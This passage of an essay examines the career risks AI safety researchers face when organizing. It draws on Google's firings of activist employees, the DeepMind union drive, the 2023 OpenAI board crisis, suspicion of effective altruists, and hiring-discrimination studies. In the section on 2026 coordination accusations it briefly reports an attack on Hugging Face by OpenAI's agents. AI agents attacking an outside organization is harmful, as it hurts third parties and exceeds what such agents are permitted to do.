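Two months later, on November 25, Google fired four software engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. They said the company had fired them for organizing against its work with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had broken its data security policies by opening documents "outside the scope of their jobs", according to another Fortune report (2019). It also fired Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser message telling colleagues they had the right to organize.

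Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that Duke, Rivers and Waldman had found signs in internal documents that Google intended to work for the border agency. This research made their campaign possible, but it also gave management a reason to dismiss them. Duke said that he and his colleagues had protested against the policy when Google introduced it, because they could see how the company might use it against people it disliked. To tell whether Google fired them for organizing, one would need to know whether it also fired employees who opened such documents but had not organized.

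The labor board brought a case in 2020 over only two of the firings. It added the other three after President Biden replaced its general counsel. Berland settled separately in July 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The trial began the next month and stopped over a dispute about whether Google's legal chief, Kent Walker, had to testify. In March 2022, more than two years after the dismissals, the remaining workers settled on undisclosed terms. None of them got their jobs back. Their lawyer told Dave and Love that the workers were emotionally exhausted.

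The case revealed Project Vivian, a campaign Google ran between 2018 and 2020. According to a judge who read the documents, Google's director of employment law said its purpose was to "engage employees more positively and convince them that unions suck". The materials included training for managers on campaigning against unions among the people they supervised. These documents are good evidence that Google opposed unions, but they don't prove that it fired the engineers for that reason.

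The settlement also left unresolved Google's legal argument that employees have no right to dictate whom the company does business with. This matters to safety staff because a researcher who demands that her company postpone a model would probably face a similar argument.

### Protests over Israel and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2024 Google fired employees after protests over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Some of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed their state-law claims but let their Civil Rights Act claim proceed, according to Bloomberg's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025). The employees could bring that claim because they had also complained of discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. Safety staff could not bring such a claim over a protest about a model's risks.

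Google removed its pledge against weapons and surveillance work from its website in February 2025, nearly seven years after the Maven letter. Several hundred employees signed a petition to restore it. One of the petition's organizers, an AI research engineer at DeepMind, also handed out flyers about Google's work for the Israeli military. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) reports that meetings with human resources left the engineer with the strong impression that the company discouraged such criticism. The engineer then distributed more flyers and posters. Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025, though Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates the dismissal to September.

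This is one side's account, because Foxglove, a British campaign group, supports the engineer's claim before an employment tribunal. If it is accurate, working at a leading AI lab did not protect an individual organizer. The claim also alleges discrimination based on the engineer's belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. If that argument succeeds, a safety researcher in Britain might argue that her convictions about AI deserve the same protection.

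In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later grew to about a thousand. This time the company kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

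Nolan's sources attribute the difference from 2018 mostly to employees' loss of bargaining power. Layoffs across the industry have made engineers more cautious, and managers hope that AI will replace some of them. Google also had less room to refuse. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had not, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google could satisfy its staff in 2018 by giving up one contract, but refusing in 2026 would have risked a much larger penalty, and the Pentagon could have turned to Google's rivals.

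Safety demands often resemble the 2026 case more than the 2018 one, because an AI company that postpones a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A petition of the same size would therefore probably achieve less against a major launch than the Maven petition did.

### The union at DeepMind

A few days after the Pentagon deal, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU announced that 98% had voted in favor, but *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only CWU members at DeepMind voted, while the union would represent about 1,000 people. The effort began before the deal. The Central Arbitration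 Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), published the previous November, records an application from the same unions concerning Google UK.

On May 19 Google refused to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the arbitration committee to compel recognition. By December a ballot of about 1,200 employees was approaching.

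DeepMind described the union recognition request it had declined as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Management's main argument is now that the law limits bargaining to such matters, as Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. In Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the unions ask to bargain on exactly those subjects. So the staff could win the ballot and still have no legal right to negotiate over weapons. They would have to use the union's collective strength to get management to discuss the subject.

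The form also promises that Google will not learn who signed it, which involves the same trade-off as a secret resignation pledge.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had supported the union, resigned publicly in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticizing DeepMind. In early November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that Google had changed the contracts of new hires and said it did not apply the restriction to former employees, but that researchers wanted it to amend the old contracts too. By December, Google was considering this, according to Steinhorn.

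Union supporters told Steinhorn that management had become "timid" since Liguori's resignation. They have an interest in saying so, and the ballot gives Google a reason to be careful. The law has also changed in the unions' favor. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, but only after Parliament had given unions a right to enter workplaces.

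### Large concessions and a few punishments

Google often made concessions to the many and, by the organizers' accounts, punished a few:

| Dispute | Google's response to the demand | Reported punishment of organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Drone contract, 2018 | Declined to renew, about two months after the letter | None reported at the time |
| Sexual harassment, 2018 | Changed its policies within a week or so | Two say they lost duties or faced demotion, two and five months after the walkout |
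| Border agency, 2019 | No known concession | Five engineers fired, most of them within a year of starting to organize |
| Weapons pledge, 2025 | Did not restore it | One engineer fired, seven or eight months after the pledge was removed |
| Pentagon deal, 2026 | Kept the deal | None reported by early May |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Refused recognition, then entered talks | None reported by early December |

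Taking part in a large protest seems to have been fairly safe, but leading one was apparently much riskier. Two of the seven walkout organizers (29%), Whittaker and Stapleton, said publicly that Google had retaliated against them. Even if Google had punished a hundred people over the walkout, they would have made up only 0.5% of participants. The share of organizers who faced retaliation could be higher than 29%, since Whittaker and Stapleton wrote that they were not the only ones, or lower, if Google was telling the truth about its reorganizations.

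The delays between organizing and punishment make it harder to tell whether one caused the other. A company under public scrutiny has a reason to wait, but the longer it waits, the more likely it is that something else explains the punishment. Google gave a different reason in each case where its explanation is known, and it never cited organizing, but a company's stated reason is weak evidence of its actual one.

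Little is recorded about what happened to employees who had not organized, which is the most important question for quiet insiders. Some gained, because the new harassment policies covered everyone. Some also lost a little. Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, according to a former employee who had resigned over that contract. This made later organizing harder, and by 2026 some staff had not heard of the letter about the Pentagon deal. None of these accounts describes a manager shutting out a quiet employee for sharing the organizers' views, but such exclusion would rarely become public.

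### What is different for AI safety staff

Safety researchers are harder to replace than most of the employees in these disputes. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers worry a great deal about losing researchers and that the lab has had no layoffs in years. But being hard to replace gives one conspicuous organizer less protection than it gives a whole team.

AI executives also say publicly that they share their safety staff's concern, whereas Google never claimed to share its engineers' objections to the border agency. An executive who has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe can't easily call staff disloyal for worrying about one. The study of football protests suggests that sympathetic employers treat protesters better. Staff can also quote the company's own promises back to it.

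However, Google's record gives some reason to doubt that such promises help much. Three of the fired engineers sued the company for violating the "Don't Be Evil" clause of its code of conduct, and later settled. The weapons pledge was more specific, and Google removed it when its plans changed. A dispute may even become more bitter when employees and executives share a concern, because employees who petition about safety imply that executives are failing by their own standards.

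Safety staff are also more exposed to one of the reasons Google gave in 2019, a security violation. The engineers had to search for documents about the border agency, but safety researchers handle confidential test results every day and often discuss related work with people outside the company. A manager who wants to cite a violation may therefore find one easily.

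## Check for distrust of effective altruists and the safety community since November 2023

Most accounts of suspicion at OpenAI toward safety researchers and their outside friends begin in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and commentators blamed effective altruism. The directors acted on their own, without a petition or campaign by safety staff. Organizers therefore can't have caused any distrust that dates from that week, although later organizing could have made it worse.

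### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had lost confidence in him. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were two of the board's six members. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, according to *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer.

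By Monday, November 20, employees were signing a letter in which they called on the directors to resign and threatened to move en masse to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Nearly everyone signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days earlier. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

The safety community lost influence directly when two sympathetic OpenAI directors fought the chief executive and lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That loss of influence could have happened without anyone distrusting safety staff.

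### Two explanations of the firing

Commentators blamed effective altruism for the crisis at OpenAI almost immediately. On November 20, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the crisis with the collapse a year earlier of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and turned out to be a fraud. In Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Axios' *How OpenAI is testing tech’s shibboleths* (2023) said that much of the board believed avoiding an AI apocalypse matters far more than making money from AI products. According to this explanation, the directors fired Altman because they thought he was commercializing a dangerous technology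 too fast.

The directors gave a different reason. Toner said in May 2024 that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and she rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened them, Fortune (2024) reported. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, McCauley similarly described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from the company's senior leaders.

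Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, but senior people at OpenAI support parts of their account. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The board's size also counts against a purely ideological explanation, because Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes and could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo.

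The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had reason to welcome that finding because it reassured customers, but the finding still contradicts the claim that the directors acted on a belief about AI's dangers. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also concluded that the directors were free to fire Altman, although his behavior did not oblige them to.

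Altman disputes the directors' account. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, he denied that they had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to Piedmont Exedra. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board, because Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a moneymaking company.

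Safety and candor are hard to separate completely, because some of the disputed statements were about safety. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The journalist Keach Hagey reported this in a book on OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes. A director who feared AI would have been especially alarmed to be misled about a safety review. Effective altruism may therefore have influenced how seriously Toner and McCauley took Altman's conduct, but that is a guess about their motives.

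Talk of a plot also began that weekend. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." According to Drew, Sutskever testified that after the firing the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, which might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever also named Toner as the person who suggested it. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly called that false and disputed his recollection that the other directors were supportive. To a suspicious executive, even a brief conversation with Anthropic could have looked like proof that a network of friends was trying to take over the company.

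The evidence supports the directors' explanation better than the ideological one. But executives act on what they believe, so an employee with ties to effective altruism could have come under suspicion after the crisis even if effective altruism had nothing to do with the firing.

### Three things a manager might distrust

When executives or investors complain about "effective altruists" or "doomers", they could be objecting to a belief, to a network of people, or to employees who act against management. An employee may fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and organizing affects each kind of distrust differently:

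| Object of distrust | Who comes under suspicion | What organizing adds |
|---|---|---|
| The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | Anyone who argues for caution, with or without ties to the movement | Little, since colleagues usually know the signers' views already |
| Membership in the safety community | People with past jobs, grants or friends there, even if they have never objected to anything | More if outside groups help to run the campaign |
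| Willingness to act against management | Anyone who has gone over an executive's head or might do so | The most, because a hostile petition is such an act |

Many executives at the leading companies hold the belief themselves, so they can hardly distrust everyone who shares it. Amodei said he mostly agreed with Jacob Coxon, and Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, was among the leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The belief may still irritate a manager when it threatens a launch date, but then she is objecting to its effect on her product.

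The crisis of 2023 gave executives a more direct reason to fear people who would act against them. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and led much of its research, and Platformer did not list him among the directors who had worked in effective altruism. His loss of standing after the vote therefore looks more like a response to his vote than to his associations. His team had not voted, so its worsening shortage of chips could be spillover, but his absence alone might explain it.

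### Leopold Aschenbrenner's account

The most detailed account of a loyalty investigation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Sutskever's Superalignment team whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He had strong ties to effective altruism. According to a *Fortune* profile by Goldman (2025), he had co-founded its Columbia University chapter and worked at the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity. The Decoder mentioned these ties when it covered his dismissal, but added that nobody knew whether they had played a part. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked internal information.

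Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or key research secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he said, he shared the memo with a couple of directors. By his account, leadership was very unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

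In the spring of 2024, he said, a conversation with a lawyer quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and on whether the government should be involved, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then went through his digital files and found that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers. He said that this was normal practice at the time and that he had first checked the document for sensitive material. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

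He also said OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Both statements could be technically true if executives objected to his going to the board rather than to what he wrote. That would still be a serious problem for safety staff, who may have only the board to appeal to when the chief executive disagrees with them.

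The dismissal and OpenAI's official reason for it are well documented, but the loyalty questions rest on Aschenbrenner's word, and he had an interest in presenting himself as the victim of a bad process. But he also said he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would have had to sign an agreement that limited what he could say. Some former colleagues told Goldman that he was abrasive and did not mind annoying executives, and Aschenbrenner admitted to Patel that he could have been more diplomatic. He may therefore have lost his job partly because of his manner, even if he was right about security.

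If his account is accurate, it provides little evidence about distrust of effective altruism itself, because he did not mention any question about the movement. The questions about AI progress concerned his beliefs, and those about loyalty and the board crisis concerned what he might do. The question about his whole team is the strongest sign of spillover, since it suggests that someone at OpenAI thought of the team's loyalty as collective.

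The account also does not show that organizing caused the suspicion. The interrogation took place about two months before the June 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign the letter for Altman's return, the largest organized action in the company's history, because it did not call for an independent board, though he thought the directors should probably resign.

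That refusal may have drawn attention to him, because when nearly everybody signs a petition, executives can easily see who didn't. Aschenbrenner recalled that the two most senior people who did not sign, Jan Leike and Andrej Karpathy, had both left by June 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that many other nonsigners had left too. But people who doubted Altman had their own reasons to leave, so their departures don't show that OpenAI pushed them out. A petition that pleases management can expose dissenters just as a hostile one exposes its signers, but there is little evidence that OpenAI used the letter this way.

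### Why companies avoid the label

Anthropic's leaders have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism while working closely with people from the movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and that it seemed "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there. Dario Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, had worked with Aschenbrenner on the small staff of the FTX Future Fund, according to Goldman.

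Critics from within the movement considered these denials less than candid. For a safety researcher wondering how Anthropic would treat her, the appointments are better evidence than the interviews. A company that distrusted the whole network would not have let one of the network's best-known members lead the rewriting of its safety policy, or put another in the chief executive's office. So the leaders' reluctance to use the movement's name is weak evidence that they distrust its people. However, Anthropic may trust a few senior figures without trusting an unknown researcher who has the same friends.

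Axios observed in 2023 that shared effective altruist beliefs had made it easier for AI companies to recruit people who held them. But after FTX's collapse and the OpenAI crisis, companies had commercial reasons to avoid association with the movement, and by 2025 they also had political ones. That October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would favor it. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires with $1 billion, was behind the public's distrust of AI.

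Sacks did make these accusations, but money and shared beliefs don't prove the plot he described. People can fear for their jobs or privacy without a billionaire prompting them. His remarks matter to safety staff because the government buys AI, regulates it and can punish a company it dislikes. An executive who fully trusts her safety researchers might still ask them to keep quiet about their connections, or prefer an applicant without any. This pressure came from the White House and was directed at donors, lobbying and a rival view of regulation, and it had little to do with staff petitions.

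### The accusations of coordination in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, critics began to use employees' actions as evidence of a plot. On September 15, a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) described the resignation as part of an organized media strategy. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked toward artificial general intelligence, conceded that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. But he pointed out that before working at an AI company, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds.

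Goertzel also repeated a claim that Coxon received a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022 from a foundation close to the movement. He credited the figure to another group's reading of the foundation's filings but called the exact amount "online gossip", because the records no longer seemed to be public. Even if Coxon did receive the scholarship, it would show only that he had worried about AI before he helped to build it. Goertzel would have needed something like messages about the timing of the resignation, or an account from someone who took part, to show that others had planned it.

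The *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published a longer version of the charge on October 29. Wang (2026) alleged in *INVESTIGATION* that effective altruists were making a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He claimed they exploited three events: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation.

Some of the connections Wang lists are real and relevant. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organizational support to *Pacing the Frontier*. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. People from the effective altruism movement therefore helped organize the letter.

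Other connections Wang cites are much weaker. Hedley has had an account on the movement's online forum since 2015. Another Guidelight leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funding from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Wang also counts Adler's earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although that institute exists to promote technological progress. In a field this small, an investigator could find similar links between almost any two people who have worked on AI policy.

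Wang also overstates what the signers asked for. He writes that they called on the government to slow AI development, but they asked only for help developing the tools to do so. The signers also came from well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. One, John Schulman, was chief scientist of Thinking Machines. A letter with more than a thousand signers needs coordination, and Wang quotes an acknowledgment of the two nonprofits' help, so the organizers do not seem to have hidden it. His evidence supports the claim that a network assisted a public campaign, but not that it secretly staged a crisis.

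Critics who want stricter limits on AI also distrust effective altruists. Williams (November 2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. Executives may therefore distrust a quiet insider with ties to effective altruism because they think she will side with outsiders, while outsiders may distrust her because they think she already sides with the executives. Joining a petition might improve her reputation with the outsiders but damage it with the executives.

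### What organizing adds to existing suspicion

Neither Goertzel nor Wang manages safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, so their articles don't establish what executives there believe, but they do show how organizing could deepen distrust that began for other reasons. Within about three months, even a letter as mild as *Pacing the Frontier* was being cited as evidence of infiltration. A petition that attacked management and had help from the same nonprofits would be easier to present as infiltration.

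How much damage such a petition would do depends on what an executive thinks beforehand. Suppose she is trying to judge whether a safety researcher would side with outsiders against the company. Suppose also that a researcher who would do so is four times as likely to sign a hostile petition as one who wouldn't. The numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives the change in her opinion after the researcher signs:

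| Her estimate before the petition | Her estimate after | Increase |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

An executive who already distrusts the researcher barely changes her mind, as people who favor organizing would expect. One who trusts the researcher becomes somewhat warier. The researcher loses most with an undecided executive, and the 2023 crisis may have left many executives undecided. The ratio of four also depends on the petition. If executives sign it themselves, disloyal employees are no more likely to sign than loyal ones, and she learns almost nothing from a signature.

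The same reasoning applies to colleagues who don't sign, but with a smaller ratio, since an executive learns less about them. She learns more if she believes the safety community acts as a unit. Organizers can reduce this spillover by running a campaign without outside help and by recruiting signers with no ties to the movement, such as engineers from product teams. That would weaken the evidence that the network is behind the campaign, but the signers would still be opposing management.

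No one has published a comparison of how executives treated safety staff before and after a petition. The best available clue is the similarity between two sets of complaints. The safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 said that their contacts with outside researchers had counted against them, and Aschenbrenner had said much the same in 2024, before most of the organizing. If all of them are right, OpenAI's objection to such contacts predates the petitions.

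## Check for screening in hiring

A manager who distrusts the safety community can act on that distrust most easily when hiring. Rejecting an applicant angers no teammates, and the applicant rarely learns the reason. So if organizing does make managers warier of people who never signed anything, that wariness is likely to affect hiring decisions, though it would be hard to prove.

### How a company could screen without a written rule

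American labor law's protection of union and other group activity covers job applicants as well as employees, according to *Discrimination Based on Union Membership or Support* (2008), a chapter of the legal handbook Employment Discrimination. It probably doesn't cover an applicant rejected for going to effective altruism conferences. Still, the legal risk gives a company reason not to put a policy of rejecting such applicants in writing.

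A company may not need a formal policy to screen out candidates who are concerned about AI safety. A résumé can reveal a fellowship in AI safety or a job at an outside evaluator, and a recruiter who has heard an executive complain about "doomers" may quietly put it aside. An interviewer can ask what the candidate would do if the company released a model she thought was dangerous. That is a fair question for a job that involves secrets, but an honest answer could impress one interviewer and alarm another.

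Referrals matter too, because employees often recommend people they know for specialist jobs. If managers stop asking safety staff for names, fewer candidates from the safety community will reach an interview, even if the company rejects nobody. Managers can also change who applies by redefining the job, for example from alignment research to security engineering. But the team may have needed security engineers, so the change alone is weak evidence of screening.

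### What rejecting the safety community would cost

Employers worry about leaks. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and said they had "mishandled sensitive information" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three deny leaking to the press. An executive who believes people like them are more likely to leak may see screening as ordinary caution.

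Suppose she is right, and 1% of ordinary hires and 3% of hires from the safety community would leak something damaging. These numbers are invented. If she rejects 100 candidates from the safety community, she turns away 97 people who wouldn't have leaked and 3 who would. The 100 ordinary hires who replace them will include 1 leaker, so she prevents only 2 leaks. A company that hires 900 ordinary candidates and 100 from the safety community can expect 12 leakers, and screening would only reduce that to 10.

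Screening could still make commercial sense if leaks are expensive enough. Suppose each rejected candidate would have been worth $200,000 more to the company than the replacement. Rejecting 100 of them to prevent 2 leaks costs $20 million, so screening pays only if a leak costs more than $10 million on average. If a hostile campaign convinced the executive that the safety community's leak rate was 6%, the executive would expect screening to prevent 5 leaks and to pay once a leak cost more than $4 million. Organizing could therefore persuade an executive who was already close to screening to start, although even at that rate 94 of the 100 candidates would be harmless.

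This calculation includes only the company's own costs. If the replacements are worse at finding dangerous flaws in a model, much of the harm falls on other people.

### Experiments with fictitious applicants

Researchers can test for screening by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in one detail. Experiments on union supporters are the closest comparison to the safety community.

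For *Hiring Discrimination against Pro-Union Applicants* (2015), Baert and Omey sent two applications to each of 280 private-sector vacancies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, between October 2013 and March 2014. The jobs were for machine operators, clerks, industrial engineers and management assistants. Both applicants had the same qualifications, but one belonged to a trade union's youth wing and the other to a drama club. Employers invited 51 (18%) of the drama club members to an interview and 40 (14%) of the union members, or 22% fewer. When Baert and Omey also counted weaker signs of interest, such as a request for more information, the totals were 86 and 80, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

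*Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat* (Nüß 2023) studied 13,000 applications to German employers between 2017 and 2021. Applicants who listed a union membership received 15% fewer interview invitations, even though German law forbids such discrimination. Those who revealed their sympathies only through social media accounts that liked and shared unions' posts received 10% fewer. Many safety researchers argue about AI under their own names on public forums, where recruiters can find their posts just as easily.

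In the United States, by contrast, Kreisberg and Wilmers (2022), in *Blacklist or Short List*, found no difference in callbacks between union supporters and other applicants for entry-level jobs that required no college degree. They suggest that American unions have become so weak that employers no longer bother to screen for their supporters. But the researchers sent only 1,025 applications, all in Chicago according to Nüß, and an experiment of that size could easily miss a gap as small as the one in Germany.

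Employers seem to screen applicants most when they fear the group those applicants belong to. In Belgium, union members did worse in more heavily unionized sectors. In Germany, discrimination was strongest at firms that had no collective agreement but were in well-organized sectors. These firms had the most to fear from a new union. If AI companies behave the same way, recruiters will have more reason to screen once safety staff start winning disputes.

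Nüß also checked whether strikes made discrimination worse, which comes close to testing the warning about organizing directly. His applicants were fictitious and had never joined a strike, so any increase would be spillover from other workers' strikes. He found weak evidence that discrimination rose in sectors that had been through an intense strike, but strikes explained only a small part of the total discrimination.

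These results may exaggerate the risk for safety researchers, because an employer can replace a clerk much more easily than an alignment specialist. They may also understate it, because the experiments ended at the interview invitation, before employers could ask about loyalty.

### The British construction blacklist

In February 2009 investigators from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, raided the offices of the Consulting Association, a company run by Ian Kerr. Construction firms had been sending him the names of job applicants, which he checked against a secret index of supposed troublemakers. The regulator's *Construction employment deny list* calls this a 30-year conspiracy. The index covered 3,213 workers, and 44 firms used it, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. The checks were cheap, with Personnel Today's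 *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal* reporting an annual fee of £3,000 plus £2.20 for each person's details.

Kerr's files recorded political views and friendships as well as union activity, and many of the workers had raised concerns about health and safety. *All fired up* (2009) reports Dave Smith's account to Hazards. Smith, one of these workers, said that everything in his 36-page file related to safety, including asbestos and near-fatal accidents, and that the file included even a conversation with a site agent about a safety problem. This complicates the case for working quietly, because a worker could get onto the list by raising a concern with management in the ordinary way.

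The rejected workers could not see the list. According to Hazards, some firms dealt with Kerr only by word of mouth and so left no written record of what they learned. Hemmings writes in *Every man a capitalist* that the investigators seized only a small fraction of Kerr's information and that the rest was later destroyed. The regulator shut down the company, prosecuted Kerr and let workers see their files. In 2016 three unions reached a settlement worth millions of pounds with the construction firms.

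No evidence has emerged of a shared list at AI companies. Competition for scarce researchers should discourage one, because each company could gain by hiring the people its rivals rejected. But construction firms also competed with one another, and they still cooperated on the blacklist. AI safety is such a small field that a recruiter wouldn't need a list and could call a former colleague instead.

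### Whom the AI companies have hired

There is little direct evidence that AI companies screen out job candidates from the safety community. Warnings about such screening come mainly from forum discussions, and no prominent first-hand account from a recruiter, rejected candidate or career adviser confirms them.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Some of them may have joined before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, so recent hires are better evidence about screening. The best examples are the three researchers OpenAI later fired, who describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's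 AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people.

OpenAI almost certainly knew about these connections, because the three had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry before they joined. The company also gave Wang access to an executive's email account for recruiting, so someone from the safety community was helping to choose new staff. If the 2023 crisis had led any company to exclude people from that community, OpenAI would have been the most likely one.

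But three hires can't show how many similar candidates OpenAI turned down. Dismissing the three may also have changed how OpenAI hires. A manager who thinks hiring them was a mistake has a new reason to be wary of the next applicant from Apollo, so OpenAI's earlier decisions are an uncertain guide to its hiring since October 2026.

Some weaker evidence also counts against a general exclusion. Effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised an alignment research job at OpenAI, although the board may have listed it without OpenAI asking. Williams also complains that effective altruists are too close to AI companies, which would be odd if the companies were excluding them.

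A reputation for safety can help a company recruit. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and criticized its priorities, Anthropic hired him the same month for what Lazzaro described as almost the same job. Anthropic had little reason to mind his criticism because it was aimed at a competitor. The 2026 forum post *AI safety has 12 months left* links Anthropic's lower staff turnover partly to employees' shared views on safety. A company that relies on its safety reputation to recruit would damage that reputation if the public learned that it rejected applicants for caring about safety.

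The political pressure to avoid the effective altruist label continued in 2026. Nolan and Forlini report that the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September. This gives any company that wants military contracts a reason to prefer applicants without the label.

### Records that would reveal screening

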